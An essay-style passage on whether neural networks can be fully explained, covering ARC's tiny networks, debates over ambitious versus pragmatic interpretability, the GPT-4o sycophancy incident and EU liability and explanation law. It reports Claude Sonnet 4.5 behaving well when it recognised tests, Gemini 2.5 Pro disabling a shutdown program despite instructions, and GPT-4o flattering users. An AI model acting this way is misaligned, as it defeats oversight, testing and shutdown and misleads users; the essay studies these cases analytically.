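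A proof is a stricter test than the faithfulness scores for circuits, which usually rely on average values and a sample of inputs. It has to cover every input, and Gross and colleagues allowed for the worst values the unexplained parts could take.

The strictness also causes the main problem they found, which they call "compounding structureless errors". Suppose the part of the network we understand puts the right answer ahead by 10 points, and another 20 parts each add or subtract 1 point, with no pattern anyone can find. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the right answer still wins about 98% of the time. But in the worst case the 20 parts subtract 20 points, so a proof that allows for the worst case can't guarantee that any answer is right.

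Gross and colleagues suggest that settling for guarantees about typical cases may help. Even with these simple networks, they also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy, and none of their proofs led to a new kind of insight into the network.

### Very small networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pursued guarantees about typical cases. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

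ARC counts an estimate of how well a network performs as an explanation if someone deduces it from the network's structure rather than from testing it on inputs. For example, if the input to a single ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. We could also average the outputs for 10,000 random inputs, which would typically give an error of about 0.006. Only the calculation would count as an explanation, because we could sample the outputs without knowing how the unit works.

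ARC has spent most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. Researchers also used what they had learned to build improved versions by hand:

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of hand-built version | Does ARC claim full understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
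| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

The hand-built version of the smallest network is simple enough to follow in full. It has two ReLU units, A and B, and works like this:

1. It reads the first number. If the number is positive, A stores it and B is zero. If it is negative, B stores its size and A is zero. Either way, A minus B equals the first number.
2. It reads the second number. A becomes the second number minus the first, and B becomes the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero.
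3. If A is larger, it answers "first position". If B is larger, it answers "second position".

For the numbers 3 and 5, A ends at 2 and B ends at 0. The network outputs "first position", which is correct because 3 is smaller.

The trained version does nearly the same thing. For some inputs, it in effect multiplies the two numbers by factors that differ by about one part in 2,000, then compares the results. It makes a mistake only when the numbers are so close that this difference changes the answer, which happens about once in 13,000 times. ARC deduced this rate from the weights with a few calculations, whereas measuring it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

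ARC uses *surprise accounting* to decide whether an explanation is complete. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation relies on counts as one bit. For the smallest network, ARC checked the signs of 10 weights, the sizes of 4 weights and 4 comparisons between factors, for a total of 18 bits. It also relied on two near-equalities between factors. Each would occur by chance about once in 2,048 times and so adds 11 bits, bringing the total to 40. An explanation is complete if its total, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into training. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make those factors almost equal for the network to work.

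This standard excludes an explanation that just lists every case. ARC's analysis of the smallest network went through the cases one by one, but there were only six. In deeper networks the number of cases grows exponentially, and checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling.

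The network with 432 parameters is too deep for this approach, so ARC looked for units with a recognisable role. One tracks approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others track the largest number when one particular number is left out, in some cases after subtracting the most recent number. When the number left out is the largest, the largest remaining number is the second-largest overall. For example, if we leave out each of 3, 8 and 5 in turn, the largest remaining numbers are 8, 5 and 8. Using this idea, researchers built a network with 22 units that is right 99% of the time.

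This explains part of the trained network, but only 5 of its 16 units fit the pattern clearly. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched them to the units of the hand-built network. Nor has it dealt with the small errors in its approximations, which grow as it considers more complicated units. As a result, ARC cannot deduce the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling can measure it. ARC says that deducing accuracy this efficiently for most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk in late August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described this target as surprisingly hard to reach.

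ARC has had more success with much larger, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 units each. They approximated the average and spread of the values in each layer, with corrections for departures from a bell curve, and used these figures to calculate those for the next layer. Over a very wide range of computing budgets, this method estimated the average output more accurately than sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the error.

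These networks have 327,680 weights, so size alone can't explain why the one with 432 is so difficult. When the weights are random, many small, unrelated contributions add up to something close to a bell curve, which a few figures can describe, and there is no task to explain. Training makes the weights depend on one another in ways that help with the task, and an explanation has to capture those dependencies.

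One can object that an estimate of accuracy is not what most people mean by an explanation. A person who learns that a unit tracks the largest number so far has learned how part of the network works, even if she can't deduce the accuracy from it. And a computer might deduce the accuracy through a calculation that nobody could follow. ARC accepts this objection and says that "interpretability" may not be the best word for its approach. Its test is useful for checking whether an account omits something, but passing it would not show that anyone understands the network.

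### Explanatory optimism

The failure so far to explain 432 parameters doesn't show that it can't be done. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state the hopeful view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of "explanatory complexity", and its weak form that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no argument for either form.

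The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, a term for concepts that matter to what a network does but that no human could understand, however good the explanation. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien. Few people have thought about the largest number in a list with one number left out, but it takes only a sentence to explain. The 11 unexplained units in ARC's network may or may not turn out to be just as simple.

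One reason for optimism is that a network that does well on new inputs must contain structure, so a shorter description of it is possible. But a shorter description may be no easier to understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that this is true of zip files. An optimist therefore has to show that networks have the kind of structure people can understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare understanding with computing. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and they suggest, following the physicist David Deutsch, that some intelligences may similarly be able to understand any other in the same class. The comparison supports the claim that people can follow every step of a network's computation, which is weaker than the claim that they can understand what the steps achieve. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every multiplication in a network and would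 then have a complete record of the computation, but Jonas and Kording had such a record for their chip and still lacked an explanation.

The principle is also hard to refute. If researchers failed to understand a network, an optimist could reply that they needed more time or better tools, or that the network was outside the class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that someone still has to define the class and say how to measure "most" of a network's behaviour. Until then, the principle is more of a research programme than a testable claim.

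They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak form to be true. This seems right for research that aims at a complete explanation, but too strong for interpretability research in general. Gao and colleagues predicted from one small circuit that their model would fail on long nested lists. That prediction would have been just as useful if most of the model's other concepts had been alien.

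### Is the valuable part unexplainable?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, a preprint from March 2026, takes nearly the opposite view. Cheng compares language models with *expert systems*, programs from the 1980s whose designers interviewed human experts and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

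1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models, as decades of experience have shown.
5. So the rules cannot describe everything the model can do, which contradicts the second step.

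Cheng concludes that the abilities that make language models better than expert systems are exactly those that no set of readable rules can capture.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step it means any set of readable rules that anyone could write. But the fourth step relies on experience with the rules that people actually wrote, mostly by asking experts what they knew. That experience shows that interviews are a poor way to find the rules. Better rules might still be found another way, for example by studying a trained network.

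In one sense, a language model's weights and the instructions for multiplying and adding them are already a complete set of rules for the model. This set is exactly as capable as the model, so Cheng has to exclude it as unreadable, which is reasonable. But the claim that every sufficient set of rules would also be unreadable needs a separate argument, and the history of expert systems doesn't provide one.

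Even if no readable explanation is complete, the part it leaves out may not be the valuable part. Cheng describes the new conclusion as stronger than Rao's complexity gap theorem. It is much stronger, because the theorem does not concern value. For example, the rule for the 101 switches contains everything useful about the device and leaves out only one arrangement, which will almost certainly never occur.

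Cheng also argues that describing a network must always lose something, because human concepts are discrete while networks are continuous. But computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so a running network is discrete as well. Discrete language can also describe continuous things exactly. For example, "all the points one metre from here" describes every point of a sphere.

Cheng argues that a language model cannot fully explain itself, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some statements about numbers undecided. But it doesn't rule out a system that contains a full description of itself. Programmers have written many programs that print their own code, for example.

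Cheng also objects that if a larger system explained the model, we would then need someone to explain the larger system. We might not need this if we could check the larger system's explanation ourselves, because the validity of a proof of the kind Gross and colleagues wrote doesn't depend on who produced it. But people can check that a proof is valid and still not understand why the network works.

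Cheng extends the thesis beyond language models to any system that learns complex skills through many interacting parameters. ARC's small networks are evidence against this general claim. In all three cases in the table, researchers used what they understood to build a network that did better than the trained one, so they could explain most of what was valuable about the trained network. Cheng could fairly answer that finding the second-largest number is too simple to count as a complex skill.

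To make the same comparison for a language model, researchers would have to write a program using only the parts they have explained. No such program currently comes close to matching a large model. Cheng's thesis predicts this, but so does the simpler hypothesis that researchers have explained very little of these models so far.

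## Acting on an incomplete causal account

Nobody can yet explain a whole language model, but companies still have to decide whether to release one, investigators have to work out why one misbehaved, and courts have to decide who pays for the damage. They all work from partial accounts. Whether a partial account is good enough depends on the decision, and interpretability researchers disagree about how complete an account they should aim for.

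### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability as a goal. They regard AI models as *complex systems*, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from large-scale patterns.

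They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a person to keep an explanation of it in mind. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, and if a paragraph could replace the weights, nobody would have needed such a large model. This is a persuasive argument that one paragraph can't explain everything, but an explanation can be useful even if nobody can keep all of it in mind. Engineers understand an airliner although none of them remembers the whole design, because they can look up one part at a time.

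Their argument about rare cases is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the common patterns and drops the exceptions, where accidents often happen. The one arrangement of the 101 switches that broke the majority rule would almost never occur by chance, but someone who wants to make a model misbehave will search for one like it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott then list methods that raised hopes and disappointed:

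- *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In a 2020 test, the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of sentences.
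- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. Those parts accounted for less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly.
- *Sparse autoencoders* re-express a model's internal signals as a small number of active features. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

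Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns so far are "roughly nonexistent". Their list is mixed, since saliency maps describe inputs and their failure is weak evidence about circuits. The article also predates Gao and colleagues' successful prediction about nested lists, but that prediction concerned a small model designed to be easy to analyze, so the criticism still mostly applies to large models.

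Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour *representation engineering*. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many units that goes with, say, honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it, without needing to know how the network computes it. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and conclude that single components reveal little. This is weak evidence, because a model with backup components would also behave much the same, even if each component had a clear function.

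### Google DeepMind's change of plan

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes a Google DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Approximations of a model's internal signals still contained significant errors that did not seem to be going away, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Newer models also reason at length and call other programs, so there is more to explain.

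The team now asks researchers to choose a *proxy task*, a problem on today's models where success or failure is clear and success would be a step towards the real goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to derive a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponds to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

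They had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. However, Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention removes the awareness or has another side effect, and that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse. The 8% is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic didn't need an exact figure to stop relying on the 0%.

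In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given mathematics problems to solve but faced a shutdown before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed not to resist. The researchers read its written reasoning, without looking inside the model, and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

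The experiment shows that the unclear priority was necessary for the resistance in that setting, so a company could reasonably fix the prompt. But the experiment does not show how the model would behave if it had some other reason to avoid a shutdown.

Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by what it helps people do. The team says it learned this from its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, when it spent months reducing their approximation errors without knowing what error would be small enough. It learned more by testing a prediction that detectors built from the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

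### The reply

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of the OpenAI team that trained the sparse models, defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks. The essay compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give the programmer a misleading picture. With a proper debugger, she can inspect everything and often discovers several wrong assumptions she hadn't noticed making. Inspecting everything matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is hiding its aims until it has an opportunity.

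The essay also argues that understanding is likely to stay useful for longer. Someone who repairs a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works can better judge whether it will still work on those systems.

According to the essay, every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. The essay treats this as room for improvement, which is fair, but the strictest tests can't yet distinguish a better method from a worse one.

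A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable, because no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. A weaker goal is that a person could answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, she would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which is Hempel's problem of provisos again. The commenter asks what makes the project ambitious rather than pragmatic if we settle for an answer that is merely well supported.

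The objection seems right about certainty, but the programmes still differ. A researcher with a partial method can test a suspicion she already has, such as that Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested. Ruling out problems that nobody has thought of requires some assurance about the rest of the network, which only the ambitious programme tries to provide. Another commenter adds that partial methods may become less reliable with use. If developers train a model until a detector of dishonesty stops firing, they may get an honest model or one whose dishonesty the detector misses.

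The pragmatic programme has critics. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, or promised results within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that interpretability methods now have to beat simpler methods that never look inside the model, so work survives if it beats them, whether or not it produces understanding. A proxy task that tests understanding directly can answer part of this objection. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

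By autumn 2026 the disagreement was still unresolved. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead. Others are still pursuing it, including ARC, which studies tiny networks, and the organisers of a workshop on statistical physics for ambitious interpretability, whose retrospective appeared in June 2026.

### Do people and medicines meet the standard?

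*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a position paper, argues that both sides apply a standard to AI that they don't apply elsewhere. Employers choose people for high-stakes jobs by how they behave, without scanning their brains. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how either works. The paper proposes that researchers judge every method, whether or not it looks inside the model, by how well it predicts the model's behaviour in increasingly unfamiliar conditions.

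In a first trial on a small language model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, a detector that read the model's internal signals did no better than chance on unfamiliar data. Its Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened and is 0 for perfect predictions, was 0.501. A method based only on the model's behaviour scored 0.104. This is a reason not to assume that internal evidence is more reliable. But the detector was simple, and we can infer little from its failure about what a researcher could predict from a good account of the mechanism.

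One reply is that people and medicines have longer records. Surgeons have used anaesthetics since the 1840s, and psychiatrists have used lithium since 1949. A long record can partly replace an explanation, since it lets us estimate a drug's risks without knowing how the drug works. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction probably affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000, because a reaction that common would appear at least once among 3,000 patients 95% of the time.

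But a popular chatbot can hold 3,000 conversations very quickly, so there is no shortage of cases. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, which is a safer assumption for lithium than for AI systems. Lithium stays the same, whereas companies often replace or update their models. People constantly find new uses for a model and sometimes try to trick it. A drug also can't detect that it is in a clinical trial, but Sonnet 4.5 could often detect that it was being tested. Job applicants can also tell when they are being tested, and some have misled employers, but employers have long experience of how people behave once hired.

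So the paper is right that responsible use does not always require a complete account of the mechanism. But it is reasonable to expect more evidence where it is easier to get, and researchers can record and alter every part of a network without hurting anyone, which they cannot do to a surgeon. We can therefore ask more of AI than of people. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* accepts that everything in a network can be measured and still warns against laws that expect perfect explainability. That warning is compatible with asking developers for the evidence they can obtain.

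### Accidents without a root cause

People who investigate accidents often look for a *root cause*, the one fault that caused everything else. Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, rejects this practice in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise from the late 1990s. He argues that hospitals, power stations and transport systems have many layers of defence, such as backup equipment, training and procedures, and that a single fault rarely gets through them all. A catastrophe needs several small faults to coincide, each necessary and none sufficient without the others.

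This is very close to Hobbes's entire cause. Because only the combination of faults was sufficient for the accident, Cook thinks investigators who name one root cause are meeting a social need for something to blame. Their remedies usually block the last step before the accident. But the mixture of small faults in a system changes all the time, so the same combination was already unlikely to recur, and the new safeguard adds complexity that can fail in new ways.

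Cook goes a little too far when he says that nobody can isolate a root cause. The fire experts could reasonably single out the short circuit, because the other conditions were there every day. Cook's better point is that complex systems may lack such a stable background. If several faults come and go, which one an investigator calls "the" cause depends on which of the others the investigator treats as normal.

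### Why a chatbot began to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

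*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces part of OpenAI's first explanation, gives one main factor, too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account, which Willison (2025) compared to a good report on a service outage. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy.

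OpenAI trains its models partly with *reward signals*, scores that make a reply more or less likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose the main training signal scores a candid reply 2 points higher than a flattering one. Adding user ratings gives the flattering reply 1.5 points, and a second change gives it 1 point. Training still favours the candid reply if only one change is made, but with both it favours the flattering reply by half a point. Given the rest of the training, the two changes would then be jointly sufficient for it to favour flattery, and each would be necessary.

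OpenAI's evidence for its actual explanation is uneven:

| Claim | Evidence OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| The update as a whole made the model more sycophantic | Early use after release showed the problem, and the company went back to the previous version |
| Each change was harmless separately | Each looked beneficial in its own tests, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| The changes produced the problem in combination | No test that left out some changes and kept others |
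| User ratings pushed the model towards agreement | They can sometimes favour agreeable replies, so they "likely" added to the shift |
| Memory made the problem worse | It did in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The second row matters for the third. If nobody measured sycophancy when testing the separate changes, one of them may have caused most of it, in which case it would be wrong to say that harmless changes combined badly. To find out, OpenAI could train versions of the model with different combinations of changes. Three changes give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. Training also involves chance, so OpenAI might need several runs of each combination. Replaying one conversation exactly would not help, because the changes acted through training.

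OpenAI could stop the harm without any of this. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so it didn't matter which one was responsible. This worked because the company had kept a version it knew was better. Keeping the useful changes while dropping the harmful ones requires the more detailed account.

Cook would also count the decision to release the update among the causes. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release. On Cook's view, this guards mainly against a repeat of the same failure. OpenAI also promised to let qualitative concerns block a release and to invite some users to test updates early. These measures are more likely to catch a problem that nobody has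 identified yet.

### Proving a defect in court

A court can't postpone its judgment until researchers understand the product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) deals with this by changing what an injured person has to prove. It covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under a correction of May 2026, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones.

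Suppose a company sells a heating system controlled by a neural network, and a customer's house burns down. She has to prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so she can prove a defect without showing how it arose.

If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If it fails to, the court must presume that the system was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of that defect.

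The most important rule for neural networks covers cases where disclosure isn't enough. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. She shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

An expert might run the controller on that evening's temperature readings and find that it often leaves the heater at full power in similar conditions. This could show that a defect is likely, even if nobody can say which weights are responsible. The company can then rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the fire started in a wire unrelated to the heating. Under the rule, complexity alone therefore doesn't prove a defect, and a claimant with only a suspicion will still lose.

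The articles do not define "likely" or "excessive difficulties", so the rule's effect will depend largely on national courts. It should help most in countries where judges normally require near certainty. There are precedents for ruling without a full causal account. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2017 vaccine case in which the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, although there was no scientific consensus. In 2015 the same court held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty.

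A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence under certain conditions. Adequate testing is enough to discover that a controller overheats, even if nobody can explain its weights, so a network's obscurity need not excuse the manufacturer and undo the help that the presumption gives.

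If an electrician's careless work also contributed to the fire, the company's liability to the owner stays the same, although her own fault could reduce it. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a computer program wrongly refuses someone a loan, they can't use the directive, but they may have a right to an explanation.

### An explanation someone can use

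The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

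An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her data, and a list of other people's scores for comparison. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held instead that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, but the complexity of the process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

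The Court based this on people's right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the invented lending example, the lender could tell the refused man that he would have got the loan with a guarantor but not with a higher income.

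A company can often give this kind of answer even for a neural network, by running the program again with altered data. But the answer has to cover combinations of changes. If a lender refuses anyone with a low income or a past default, it is not enough to tell an applicant with both that neither change alone would have helped. She needs to know that both together would have. This kind of answer also describes what the program does without explaining why, so a person who suspects that the program uses her postcode as a substitute for her ethnicity may need more evidence.

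The credit agency had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information. The Court held that national law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.
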